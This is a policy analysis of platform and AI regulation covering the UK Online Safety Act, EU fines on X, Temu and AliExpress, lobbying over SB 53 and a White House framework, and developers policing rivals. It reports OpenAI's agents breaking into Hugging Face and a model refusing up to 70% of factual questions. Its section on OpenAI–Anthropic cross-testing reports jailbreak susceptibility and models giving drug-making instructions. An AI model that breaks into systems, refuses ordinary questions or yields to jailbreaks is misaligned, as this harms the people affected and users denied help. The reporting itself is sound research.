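Some of the worst sites have far fewer than 7 million users. In an open letter to the prime minister, charities and bereaved families described a suicide forum that a BBC report had linked to at least 50 deaths in the UK. They understood that the National Crime Agency was investigating 97 deaths (the Mental Health Foundation's *Our joint letter to Sir Keir Starmer about the Online Safety Act*). The Independent reported that they wanted Ofcom, the regulator, to supervise the forum as strictly as Facebook and Instagram. Ofcom had advised the government against using category 1 for small sites, and the charities complained that it gave no real justification.

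The government followed Ofcom's advice in February 2025. According to Parallel Parliament's *Online Safety Act 2023* (2025), a minister told the House of Lords that the government had looked for but not found a "workable and robust condition" for including small but risky services. The Act required ministers to consider how easily, quickly and widely a service spreads content, and they feared accidentally including hundreds of small, harmless sites. One peer replied that "it does not take many people to utterly ruin a victim's life".

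Samaritans, a suicide-prevention charity, had proposed a test based on risk. In LBC's *Online Safety Act ‘missing vital opportunity’ on suicide content*, it suggested the strictest category for any site that Ofcom or a coroner could reasonably link to one or more deaths. The minister replied that the Act did not allow the government to hand this decision to coroners or Ofcom. This objection concerns the Act's wording, which Parliament could amend, and not how well the test would work.

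One of the main extra duties for category 1 sites is to apply their own terms of service consistently. Ofcom's better argument, which it gave to LBC, was that this would do little about small sites that permit harmful but legal content. A forum whose rules allow such content could comply by enforcing those rules. The charities could still answer that category 1 also brings closer oversight.

The worry about harmless sites is also real. Open Rights Group describes small forums whose volunteers can't handle even the Act's ordinary burdens, including a cycling forum that survived only under new management.

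Services outside category 1 still received some scrutiny. A minister told MPs that Ofcom had set up a taskforce for small but risky services in September 2024 (Hansard, 2025), and the government promised to keep the thresholds under review. In April 2025 Ofcom opened its first investigation of an individual service under the Act, into a suicide forum. A regulator can therefore give priority to a tiny site even where the law reserves its strictest duties for the largest platforms.

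### Fines on large platforms

The Commission issued its first fine under the Digital Services Act in December 2025, ordering X to pay €120 million two years after opening the case. Bellissens (2026) explains in *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* that one of the Commission's three objections was that the blue checkmark misled people about which accounts X had verified. The others concerned X's archive of advertisements and researchers' access to data.

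It isn't clear whether X has paid its fine. TechCentral.ie's *X pays €120m fine to Europe over Digital Services Act violation* (2026) reported in March that a Commission spokesman had confirmed payment, but also that X had either paid or guaranteed payment if its appeal failed. Alaphilippe (2026), in *The DSA Showed Teeth Against X*, complained 11 days later that the Commission would not reveal which.

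BSS's *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations* (2026) reports that X now labels checkmarked accounts "premium" instead of "verified". In July the Commission accepted a plan under which X will improve its advertising archive, give eligible researchers free access to public data and stop forbidding them to collect it. X has six months to do this and must then submit an outside audit. The board of national regulators that advises the Commission considered the plan insufficient, mainly because of weak auditing, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026).

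Two larger fines went to online marketplaces. AliExpress received a €550 million fine in July for failing to stop the sale of counterfeit, unsafe and illegal products (Stan, 2026, *AliExpress fine*). Temu received a €200 million fine, and in October the Commission accepted its plan to reduce the sale of illegal goods. Much of that plan appears to be further analysis. Temu will study its risks, the limits of its moderation and whether its recommendations promote illegal products (The Brussels Times, 2026, *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law*).

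On 3 December 2026 the Commission reached a preliminary finding against Meta over scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, which Meta can still contest. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), millions of these advertisements were viewed billions of times in the EU, and the risk stayed largely unchanged through Meta's first four annual risk assessments. Only very large services have to write such assessments. If the Commission is right, one of the world's most closely watched companies repeatedly identified a hazard and did too little about it.

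The public doesn't always see what regulators learn. In early January, Alaphilippe's organisation, EU DisinfoLab, asked the Commission for the full decision against X. The US House of Representatives published the decision in mid-January as part of its campaign against European regulation. The Commission still declined to publish it, partly because publication might make companies less willing to cooperate.

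### Fines on small sites

Ofcom has mostly pursued smaller services that pose particular risks to British users. Griffiths, who directs Ofcom's online safety work, told a parliamentary committee in a letter on 6 October 2026 that the regulator had issued 31 fines to 11 providers, worth more than £7 million (Griffiths, 2026, *Online Safety Act*). Two providers had paid a total of £135,000, less than 2% of that amount.

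The best-known refusal came from 4chan, an American forum where people post anonymously. In March Ofcom fined it £450,000 for having no age checks to keep children away from pornography, £50,000 for not assessing the risk of illegal content and £20,000 for inadequate terms of service (Ofcom, *4chan fined £450,000 for not protecting children from online pornography*, 2026). The daily penalties for continued non-compliance were small. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the one for the missing risk assessment was £200 a day for at most 60 days, or £12,000 in all. When Ofcom renewed its demand for payment, 4chan's lawyer replied with an AI-generated picture of a hamster, according to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… spin your wheels*.

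Byrne (2026), a lawyer who is hardly neutral, quotes useful evidence in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case*. 4chan told an American court that it had no presence, infrastructure or operations abroad. The judge observed that Ofcom would therefore probably have to enforce any judgment in the United States, where 4chan could ask American courts for protection. Melanie Dawes, Ofcom's chief executive, conceded to MPs that if foreign courts obstruct it, Ofcom will at some point have to accept that it can't recover the money.

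The table compares the cases in early December 2026.

| Company | Penalty | Paid | Known change in conduct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | €120m, December 2025 | Paid or guaranteed | Relabelled checkmarks; promised more access to data |
| Temu | €200m | Not known | Promised five measures, October 2026 |
| AliExpress | €550m, July 2026 | Not known | Not known |
| 4chan | £520,000, March 2026 | No | None |
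| Operator of Fapello, a pornography site | £630,000, July 2026 | Not by 6 October | Not known |
| Another pornography provider | £730,000, September 2026 | Not by 6 October | Added age checks |

The payment entries for the two pornography companies follow from Griffiths's total of £135,000, which is less than either fine. McGrady (2026) reported the first fine in *Ofcom Fines Operator of Fapello.com £630,000 for AV 'Failings'*, and Ofcom (2026) announced the second.

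Ofcom has had more success changing sites' conduct than collecting fines. *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026) quotes an account of Dawes's evidence that four of the sites had blocked UK visitors and three were still running unchanged. Blocking protects most British users, although anyone who disguises their location can get round it. Nearly 80% of the 100 most popular pornography sites in the UK had age checks by March, according to SCL's *Ofcom fines 4chan £450,000 for not protecting children*. Most of them probably added the checks without being fined. This is some evidence that a regulator can change the behaviour of many companies by punishing a few, as Johnson found with workplace safety. But the most popular sites also have the most British income to lose.

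If a company refuses to pay a fine, Ofcom can use the British courts to seize its assets in the country, which the largest technology companies usually have. With companies abroad, Ofcom often has to find out who the owners are, and some companies are incorporated in places that require little disclosure. Ofcom can also ask a court to cut off a site's income or block it, but only while the site is breaking its safety duties, so it can't get such an order against a site that blocks British visitors but ignores its fine. Griffiths wants Parliament to close this gap, and to let an order cover copies of a banned site without Ofcom having to return to court.

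These cases help to separate visibility from legal reach. Reporters and politicians have paid attention to 4chan for well over a decade, but Ofcom still can't collect any money from it. X has a European headquarters in Dublin and sells advertising throughout the EU, so it has much more to lose than 4chan. The cases don't compare large and small companies under the same regulator, however, because the Commission supervises only the large ones and Ofcom began with the small ones.

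### Where people go after a ban

Large platforms often respond to pressure by removing users or whole communities. Some of those people then move to less supervised sites, much as lending moved out of regulated banks.

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2021), in *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, followed two communities that moved from Reddit to their own websites: r/The_Donald, for supporters of Donald Trump, and r/Incels, for men who resented their lack of sexual relationships. Both communities had fewer posts, active users and newcomers on their new sites than on Reddit. But the posts of users who moved from r/The_Donald showed more signs of toxicity and radicalisation, such as hostile language. The evidence for r/Incels was less clear. What people write is an imperfect guide to what they will do, so the study can't show whether the smaller, more hostile community was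 more dangerous than the larger one.

A later study, however, found that taking Parler offline did not reduce its users' total activity on fringe sites. Parler, a social network popular with the American right, went down for about six weeks in early 2021, when Amazon stopped hosting it after the attack on the US Capitol. *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media* (Horta Ribeiro et al., 2023) used records of Americans' web browsing to see where those users went. The closure raised their chance of using another fringe site on a given day by 10.9 percentage points on computers and 15.9 points on phones.

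The two results are compatible. The alternative for people who left Reddit was a new and emptier site, and many didn't move there. Parler's users could move to Gab or Rumble, which already had similar content and an audience. Displacement therefore seems to depend a good deal on whether a ready substitute exists.

### Harm per user and harm in total

The suicide forum shows how concentrated harm can be. If it had 100,000 British users, fifty linked deaths would be one for every 2,000 users. A platform with 34 million users would have to be linked to 17,000 deaths to match that rate. The comparison is partly unfair to the forum, because people who look for such a site are often already at high risk. Even so, the gap is too wide for a sensible regulator to ignore the forum because it is small.

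A large platform can easily do more total damage than a fringe site. If one in a million views of a scam advertisement leads to a loss, a billion views produce 1,000 victims. A regulator with a fixed budget might reduce more harm by making Meta check its advertisers than by pursuing a dozen obscure sites, especially if most of those sites ignore the regulator.

The same distinction applies to penalties. The three European fines total €870 million, far more than Ofcom's £7 million. But X must have had at least 45 million EU users, so its fine was at most €2.67 per user. A £630,000 fine on a pornography site with 200,000 British users would be £3.15 per user. Small sites can therefore face heavier penalties per user than large ones on paper. Large platforms are easier targets because a regulator can usually collect the money and keep asking them questions afterwards.

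### How far the comparison applies to AI

Anyone can start a fringe website with free software and a cheap server, and then it needs only an audience. An AI service also needs a capable model. As long as the best models stay on their developers' computers, someone OpenAI bans can't simply rebuild ChatGPT elsewhere, so scrutiny of a few developers can restrict what everyone else can do. An open-weight release removes much of that obstacle for small operators, such as the makers of apps that generate fake nude images.

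AI users might also lose less by moving than the people who left Reddit did. A forum is much less useful if only a third of its members follow, while a chatbot's usefulness doesn't depend on how many other people use it. The Parler study is probably the closer parallel, since many open-weight models are already available as substitutes.

Regulators may find it easier to reach AI services that need a lot of computing power. These services usually rent chips from a cloud company, which has assets and a reputation to protect, and a court could order that company to stop serving them. This would not work against someone who runs a small model on a home computer, and blocking a website doesn't delete the files people have already downloaded from it.

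A fragmented frontier would look more like a larger number of companies like X than like 4chan. Frontier developers can't easily disappear, so their home governments could expect to collect fines from them, but foreign governments might not. New York would have similar difficulty with a Chinese developer as Ofcom has with American websites, and a field with more developers would probably include more companies beyond a regulator's reach.

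## Whether lobbying offsets scrutiny

A company that can't escape a regulator can still try to weaken the rules. Olson's theory predicts that a few large companies will organise to do so more easily than many small ones. Legislators and officials have softened several AI proposals that companies opposed, but the leading developers have also lost some fights and have often lobbied against one another.

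### Money for lobbying and elections

American companies report their federal lobbying costs every quarter. OpenAI reported $260,000 for 2023 and $1.76 million for 2024, while Anthropic reported $280,000 and $720,000. Each spent roughly $3 million in 2025. Meta spent about $26 million that year, but it also lobbies on privacy, trade and many other subjects, and the filings don't divide the total by subject. These are small sums for such companies. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors was about 500 times its 2025 lobbying spending.

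Much more money has gone into elections. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political committee that can spend unlimited amounts if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments, and its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. It wants light national rules instead of separate state laws. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Hashim and Irwin reported in October that Leading the Future was struggling while opposing committees gained ground.

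Election results are a poor measure of what this money achieves. A committee that backs 20 candidates who each have an 80% chance of winning anyway can expect about 16 wins, even if its advertisements change no votes. A committee can also lose a race and still get what it wants if other legislators decide that sponsoring an AI bill isn't worth the trouble.

### How SB 53 became narrower

Changes to a bill are better evidence of influence than spending, because they show what companies might have gained. In early July 2025, California's SB 53 applied to any developer that had trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, whatever its revenue. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) then proposed a $100 million revenue threshold to spare smaller start-ups. It also proposed yearly outside audits, but only from 2030, to give the new auditing industry time to grow.

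The table compares the bill before and after amendments in early September.

| Provision | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue threshold for the full duties | $100 million | $500 million |
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Changes to the definition of a covered developer | Attorney general could make them | Legislature decides, with advice from the Department of Technology |
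| Maximum fine | $10 million | $1 million |
| Assessments of risks from internal use | Public | Confidential summaries for the state |
| Whistleblower protection for contractors | Yes | No |

In its September analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) said that legislators had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". It did not record who had asked for each change. The opponents were mostly trade groups. Three of them offered to drop their opposition if legislators amended the bill further: the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google and Meta.

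The committee printed long extracts from the three groups' joint letter, which give some clues:

- On the revenue threshold, the groups argued against any test based on a developer's size, because small companies such as DeepSeek can also build risky models. They are therefore unlikely to have led the push for a higher threshold, though they may have preferred it to the lower one.
- On fines, they still called $1 million excessive for a possible paperwork error, so they presumably disliked $10 million even more.
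- On confidentiality, they thanked legislators for reducing the detail that companies must publish, which suggests they had asked for this.
- The extracts don't mention audits or the attorney general's power to change definitions, so they can't show who wanted those provisions removed.

The higher revenue threshold helped developers with revenue between $100 million and $500 million, but not OpenAI or Google, which were far above it. The largest companies gained more from the removal of audits and the lower fines. The power that the attorney general lost was already limited, because the July version barred the office from extending the definition to less well-resourced developers without new legislation.

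One September change broadened the law. The committee's July proposal placed no duties on a developer with $50 million in revenue, however large its model, but the September version gave that developer the law's lighter reporting duties. The trade groups failed to get several things they wanted, including 60 days to correct a violation before facing a fine.

Their argument about small developers may have been sincere, and Governor Newsom had made a similar one when he vetoed SB 1047. But it was also convenient, because a law that covered every company with a risky model would have given many more companies a reason to oppose it.

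### The White House framework

The federal case is harder to reconstruct because much of it happened in private. In early May 2026 the White House was considering giving the government a formal role in vetting new AI models before release. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that officials had already briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The next table shows three versions of the plan.

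| Version | Government's role | Evidence | Reported response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Draft from early or mid-May | Compulsory 60-day evaluation, then 75 days of testing with limited users; power to block a release | Two senators' letter, citing press reports | Google, Anthropic and OpenAI executives objected |
| Draft due for signature on 21 May | Voluntary access for up to 90 days | A lobbying firm's comparison of the drafts | Musk, Zuckerberg and David Sacks objected; Trump postponed it |
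| Order signed on 2 June | Voluntary access for up to 30 days | The order itself | Anthropic welcomed it |

The last row is the best documented. The order expressly disclaims any authority to make developers get a licence or permission before releasing a model, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, found only two notable differences from the draft that Trump had rejected. The order shortened the period of access, which some in the industry had wanted to cut to 14 days, and gave the commerce secretary a role.

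Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal, both Democrats, allege that testing was once going to be compulsory. In an October letter asking the administration about industry influence, they wrote that officials made the plan voluntary and reduced its scope after executives at the three companies objected. Under the compulsory version, a developer might have waited 135 days to release a model fully. Gold (2026) first reported the letter in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*, and 李 gave a fuller account on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn in *共和党斥AI危险论，民主党质疑“大厂”影响特朗普AI政策，要求披露监管框架修改过程*.

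The senators relied on press reports for this sequence, so their letter doesn't independently confirm them. Senator Mark Warner gave the reports some support when, according to FedScoop, he told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that he had seen a draft "stronger than strictly voluntary" on the industry's participation in cybersecurity. Bessent replied that only a deadline had changed. The two men may have had different drafts in mind, since the 21 May version was already voluntary.

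Even if the compulsory draft existed, lobbying may not have ended it. Axios reported in early May that some officials already wanted the government to see new models first without being able to block them. Those officials might have won the argument inside the administration without any lobbying.

The later change, from 90 days to 30, has a clearer link to the industry. SiliconANGLE's *Trump delays AI executive order after tech industry pushback* (2026) names Musk, Zuckerberg and former White House adviser Sacks among the reported opponents, and OpenAI as a reported supporter. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* reports that AI companies and Sacks had warned that 90 days was too burdensome, but that executives at several of the largest companies told officials an order couldn't be put off forever. Trump signed once he thought enough of the industry would accept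 30 days. On this account, the companies weakened the order, but some also helped get it signed.

### A framework the public cannot read

The order left the details to a framework, which officials finished in early August. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had reviewed a draft and submitted edits in late July, according to a Politico report cited by Fortune (2026). A White House official said the administration was consulting "many more" companies. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described the arrangement as a de facto licensing system despite its voluntary label.

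Some secrecy is reasonable, since publishing a test of hacking skills might help attackers. But outsiders can't tell whether the companies' edits corrected technical errors or removed safeguards. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) adds that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could enable regulatory capture and disadvantage smaller and open-source developers. Five Democratic senators had complained about opaque standards in August, according to *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Sen. Mark Warner's office.

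The next proposals gave the industry an even larger role. *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* (Constantin, 2026) reported in September that Zuckerberg had called Trump about a proposed regulator. Warren and Blumenthal also criticised a later set of voluntary commitments, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They cited reports that Zuckerberg had played a central part in creating it and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had recruited other companies.

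Warren and Blumenthal asked the administration for the drafts of the June order, records of its contacts with companies, and the companies' answers to a 31-item questionnaire. Those documents could show who asked for each change, which the California record doesn't show. Zuckerberg's fame aided scrutiny in one respect, because it led reporters to write about his calls, and the senators could then ask questions. A similar call from the head of an obscure trade association might have gone unnoticed.

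Political attention can discourage a developer from being open about safety. According to 李's report, Republican senator Bernie Moreno wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to warn him against alarmism about AI. A developer that took this advice would tell the public less about the risks it saw.

### Laws that passed anyway

SB 53 became law despite the trade groups' objections. In September 2025 more than 50 organisations were on record in support, including unions, children's groups and AI safety groups, while nine opposed the bill or wanted further amendments. A large company can therefore attract organised opponents as well as lobbyists. This weakens Olson's prediction that the public will struggle to organise, at least on issues that existing groups care about.

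New York's RAISE Act was also weakened before it became law. The version the legislature passed in 2025 allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and the final version cut both by 90%. But ten months after California's legislators removed an audit requirement from SB 53, Illinois enacted a law that required audits. Companies that defeat a proposal in one state may only delay it until another state takes it up.

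The industry has had disappointments in Washington too. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reports that companies that had bet heavily on Trump's hands-off approach were dismayed by his plans to vet models. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reports that by September some chief executives were calling for regulation, but neither Trump nor Congress was in a hurry to act. If those calls were sincere, the lack of a federal law wasn't simply what the leading developers wanted, though a chief executive can ask for regulation in general and still lobby against each particular bill.

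### Developers on opposite sides

The leading developers often disagree about AI laws. In 2024, OpenAI opposed SB 1047, Musk supported it, and Anthropic concluded after amendments that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Anthropic was the only frontier developer on SB 53's list of supporters. It argued in its letter to the committee that the law would formalise what it and many rivals already did, and would stop developers from cutting their safety work to compete.

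That argument could come from public spirit, self-interest, or both. A law that requires what Anthropic already does adds little work for Anthropic and may add more for its rivals. Whatever the motive, when developers disagree, legislators have a well-informed source who can contradict the other developers' claims that a rule is unworkable.

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, however, all reportedly objected to compulsory federal testing. Competition between a few developers may therefore limit their influence over rules that affect them differently, but do much less to limit it when a rule would delay every developer's products.

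### Small companies have lobbyists too

Start-ups can also be politically powerful as a group. In 2024 the investor Y Combinator organised a letter against SB 1047 from more than 100 start-ups. Andreessen Horowitz campaigns for what it calls "Little Tech", and its funding of Leading the Future shows that a campaign on behalf of small companies can be as well funded as any run by large developers.

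Investors that own shares in many firms help solve the problem Olson identified. In the earlier lobbying example, none of the 100 equal firms would pay for a $10 million campaign that saved each firm $1 million. But an investor that owned a fifth of every firm would save $20 million, so it would gain even if it paid for the whole campaign. A fragmented AI industry whose firms share a few large investors could therefore lobby much like a concentrated one.

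Small companies also attract more sympathy. The California committee introduced its revenue threshold to benefit them, and even Anthropic praised the exemption for them in its letter. Both fit Stigler's evidence on small oil refiners. Legislators willing to regulate five rich companies may be reluctant to put the same duties on fifty struggling ones.

### When bad publicity discourages lobbying

Scrutiny might also weaken lobbying directly. In a 2024 study, Jinsil Kim, Miranda Welbourne Eleazar and Seung-Hyun Lee examined 3,747 observations of car makers and recalls in the United States between 2008 and 2022, and interviewed 15 lobbyists and heads of external affairs. Companies were less likely to lobby about recalls when press coverage of their recalls or their lobbying was negative, according to the Strategic Management Society's summary of the study. The companies seem to have feared that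 reporters would accuse them of putting money before safety.

The lobbying these companies gave up was apparently valuable. Earlier research, cited in the summary, associated about $417,000 of extra lobbying with one fewer recall, and a recall costs $12 million by a conservative estimate. If both figures are right, each dollar of lobbying saves about $29, so a company would need a strong fear of bad publicity to forgo it.

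However, the study shows only that companies held back from one kind of lobbying at a bad moment. Kim notes that public pressure can also lead companies to use less visible ways of exerting influence. For example, a trade association can oppose a bill without naming any of its members. A recall also gives reporters a specific fault to connect with the lobbying. The link is harder to see when an AI developer asks for a narrower definition in a bill about future risks.

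The evidence from AI is mixed. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and by September some technology executives were publicly asking for regulation. But in the same weeks, Zuckerberg reportedly spoke to Trump by phone about a regulator. Meta had not caused the break-in, so bad publicity for one developer may do little to restrain the others.

### Measuring influence

Spending is a poor guide to influence. A company may spend most when it is losing, and two companies that spend $20 million on opposite sides may cancel each other out. Some lobbying costs almost nothing, as Zuckerberg's reported calls to Trump would have. Even when a bill changes after a lobbying campaign, it might have changed anyway because the governor had doubts or the drafting was poor.

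The earlier worked example can be used to estimate how much lobbying would matter. Without help from rivals, the chance of detection was 64% among five firms and 5% among 100. If lobbying by the five halved the effectiveness of every investigation, their chance of detection would fall to 40%, still well above that among 100 firms. But if each rival also had a 1% chance of exposing a firm, the same lobbying would reduce detection among the five to 42%, compared with 65% among 100. This assumes that only the concentrated industry lobbies successfully, which is doubtful given the start-ups' record.

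A fair test would compare how much of the same proposal legislators enact for industries with different numbers of firms. Suppose they drop six of a safety bill's ten duties for an industry of five companies, but only three for an otherwise similar industry of fifty. Concentration may explain the difference. Researchers would also have to check how well officials enforced the remaining duties, since a company that fails to block a duty in the legislature can still persuade the regulator to enforce it weakly.

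A federal workplace-safety rule that applies to many industries would be more useful for this test than state laws. Researchers could compare the exemptions that concentrated and fragmented industries obtained, after allowing for how dangerous the work was and how much compliance would cost. The similar laws in California, New York and Illinois can't provide this test because the same few developers faced all three, so the differences between the laws reflect each state's politics and not the structure of the industry.

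## Rival developers as watchdogs

The case for a fragmented field depends on competitors exposing one another. In the earlier worked example, 100 firms had a better detection rate than five only if each rival had more than about a 1% chance a year of exposing a given firm. There is some evidence on whether 1% is realistic, because economists have counted who exposes corporate fraud and AI developers have publicly criticised each other for several years.

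### What competitors know and why they might keep quiet

Engineers at a frontier developer can judge a competitor in ways that few reporters can. They know how long careful safety testing takes, so they can tell when another company has released a model suspiciously soon after training it. They also use the competitor's products and work alongside its former staff. But those former staff have usually promised confidentiality, and a developer has no more right than a reporter to see a competitor's internal documents.

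A developer that exposes a rival may win some of the customers who leave, but other competitors will win some too. Suppose five equal companies share $100 billion of revenue, and a scandal costs one of them 5% of its sales, or $1 billion. If the customers spread out evenly, the accuser gains $250 million. If 100 equal companies share the same revenue, a 5% loss is only $50 million and the accuser gains about $500,000, which might not cover its legal costs. Like the small firms in Olson's theory of lobbying, each company would rather let another do the work.

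A company that accuses a rival also risks retaliation, since the rival can look for faults in the accuser. That is probably a bigger worry among five companies than among 100. A company may stay silent because it has the same fault, or because a scandal could lead to rules that bind the whole industry.

Business ties can discourage criticism too. *SpaceX backs Anthropic with data centre deal amidst Musk's OpenAI lawsuit* reports that Anthropic agreed to use a SpaceX data centre with more than 220,000 Nvidia processors. It describes the deal as a detente between Anthropic and Elon Musk, who had once criticised the company. The two companies sell competing chatbots, but each would now have something to lose by attacking the other.

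### Who exposes corporate fraud

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) studied 216 alleged frauds at American companies with more than $750 million in assets between 1996 and 2004. They started from 2,171 shareholder lawsuits and removed those that involved small or foreign companies, were dismissed, or settled for less than $3 million. They then read roughly 800 news articles per case to work out who first brought the fraud to light. By this method, the whistleblower at Enron was the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal*, not Sherron Watkins, the employee the press usually credits.

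Managers or directors revealed 64 of the frauds themselves. The table shows who exposed the other 152. The last column gives more weight to frauds that led to larger fines and settlements.

| Who exposed the fraud | Share of cases | Share weighted by penalties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Employees | 17.1% | 16.8% |
| Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls | 14.5% | 13.9% |
| Financial analysts | 13.8% | 15.9% |
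| Media | 13.2% | 23.5% |
| Industry regulators and other agencies | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Auditors | 10.5% | 7.4% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission | 6.6% | 5.7% |
| Shareholders and law firms | 6.6% | 5.8% |
| Clients or competitors | 4.6% | 1.8% |

These figures support the argument that visibility attracts scrutiny. The media's share rises sharply when larger frauds count for more, while the share of clients and competitors falls by more than half. Dyck and colleagues also found that journalists who exposed a fraud had better careers afterwards than other journalists in similar jobs. The researchers think this incentive exists only for very large frauds at very famous companies, and that nobody should expect the media to monitor smaller ones effectively.

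The figure for competitors is uncertain, however, because it rests on seven cases and the published tables don't show how many of those, if any, involved competitors. The category is labelled "client or competitor" in the table of results but "clients & suppliers" in the list of definitions. Deciding who came first also takes judgement. In a 2007 version of the study, Dyck and colleagues credited auditors with 14% of the cases and employees with 19%.

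The sample also leaves out small companies, which matter most to the argument for fragmentation. If reporters ignore these companies, competitors might expose a larger share of their problems, but a study of large firms can't show this. The sample includes only detected frauds. And securities fraud usually involves misleading investors about a company's finances, which competitors are poorly placed to check. They should be better at finding a dangerous fault in a chatbot, because they can use it.

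A group may also expose few frauds because its incentives are weak, which a government could change. American law gives people who reveal fraud against the government 15% to 30% of the money recovered. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, where these rewards are often available, but only 14% elsewhere. Auditors' share rose from 6% to 24% after the Enron scandal and the reforms of 2002. Competitors and clients exposed seven of the 114 earlier cases and none of the 38 later ones, though with numbers this small the fall could easily be chance.

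### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's models. OpenAI (2025) explains that both companies relaxed some of their external safeguards so that the tests could work. OpenAI examined Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through the public interface that paying developers use.

Each company found weaknesses in the other's models. OpenAI found that Claude was good at keeping secrets a customer had told it to protect, but easier to jailbreak than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. In tests of factual accuracy, Claude refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions. Anthropic found o3 the best behaved of OpenAI's models. According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse, and sometimes gave detailed instructions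 for making drugs.

Outsiders could have discovered much of this, because all the models were already on sale. Fortune (2026) says the companies tested one another's models before release, which would have been far more useful, but OpenAI's account refers to publicly released models. Outsiders mainly lacked the relaxed safeguards and the companies' private tests. The public may have learned more from the exercise than OpenAI did, since OpenAI said the weaknesses Anthropic found generally matched problems it was already working on.

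The companies' motives probably softened the results more than they exaggerated them. Each knew that the other was about to publish, and they released their findings on the same day in late August, about three weeks after OpenAI launched GPT-5 to replace the models Anthropic had tested. OpenAI also warned readers against sweeping conclusions. That was reasonable because some of its tests used prompts that people had designed to defeat OpenAI's models, which gave Claude an advantage.

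A developer can also cut off a rival's access to its models. On 1 August, weeks before the results came out, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude for breaking its terms of service. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) reports that OpenAI's engineers had been using Anthropic's coding tool while working on GPT-5, and that OpenAI defended its access as standard practice for comparing models and improving safety. Anthropic said it would still let OpenAI test Claude for safety, but a developer could use the same terms to shut out a critic.

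Mutual testing is easier to organise in a small industry. For every pair of developers to test each other, five developers would need ten exchanges and 50 would need 1,225. A fragmented field would have to rely on a few exchanges per company or on a shared evaluator.

### Accusations against xAI and Chinese developers

In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4 without the usual document describing its safety tests. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist working on safety at OpenAI, called xAI's approach "completely irresponsible". Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, called the release reckless. An adviser to xAI replied that the company had tested the model for dangerous abilities, and xAI published a safety document in August.

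Anyone could have noticed that the document was missing. Barak and Marks added an expert opinion, which reporters could quote, that this was unusual and mattered. Both worked for competitors, as Barak acknowledged, but their accusation was easy to check, so their motive did little harm to its accuracy. Marks also conceded that the other leading developers' practices had problems. Still, the two might have been slower to criticise their own employers. OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without such a document three months earlier.

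A better example of something only a competitor would know about is distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed roughly 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

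Outsiders already had suspicions, partly because DeepSeek's V3 sometimes identified itself as ChatGPT, but they could not have counted the accounts because the evidence was in Anthropic's records. In those records, the least famous of the three companies accounted for most of the exchanges. A reporter would probably have started with DeepSeek, which accounted for about 1%. Rivals may therefore be better than the press at noticing obscure developers, at least when those developers use the rivals' products.

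Anthropic had obvious reasons to make the accusation. It was the victim, it competes with all three companies, and it used the case to argue for tighter controls on chip sales to China. Outsiders can't check its figures without its records. Because the practice mainly harmed Anthropic, the case is weak evidence that a developer would expose a rival for something that harmed only the public.

The leading American developers also agree about the risks of open-weight models, which many of their competitors sell. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) describes the two companies' concerns. Dario Amodei of Anthropic correctly argues that a developer can't withdraw such a model or update its safeguards after release. Critics such as David Sacks reply that scrutiny of open models could turn into regulatory capture that protects the largest companies. When a few developers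 share a business model, they may point out faults in other ways of building AI more readily than faults in their own.

### What lawsuits between competitors reveal

A competitor that sues can use discovery to get documents it could not get by testing a product. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later founded xAI, sued OpenAI in 2024 for allegedly abandoning its charitable mission. In an October 2025 deposition for the case, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, confirmed he had written a 52-page memo to the board in 2023 accusing CEO Sam Altman of a pattern of lying.

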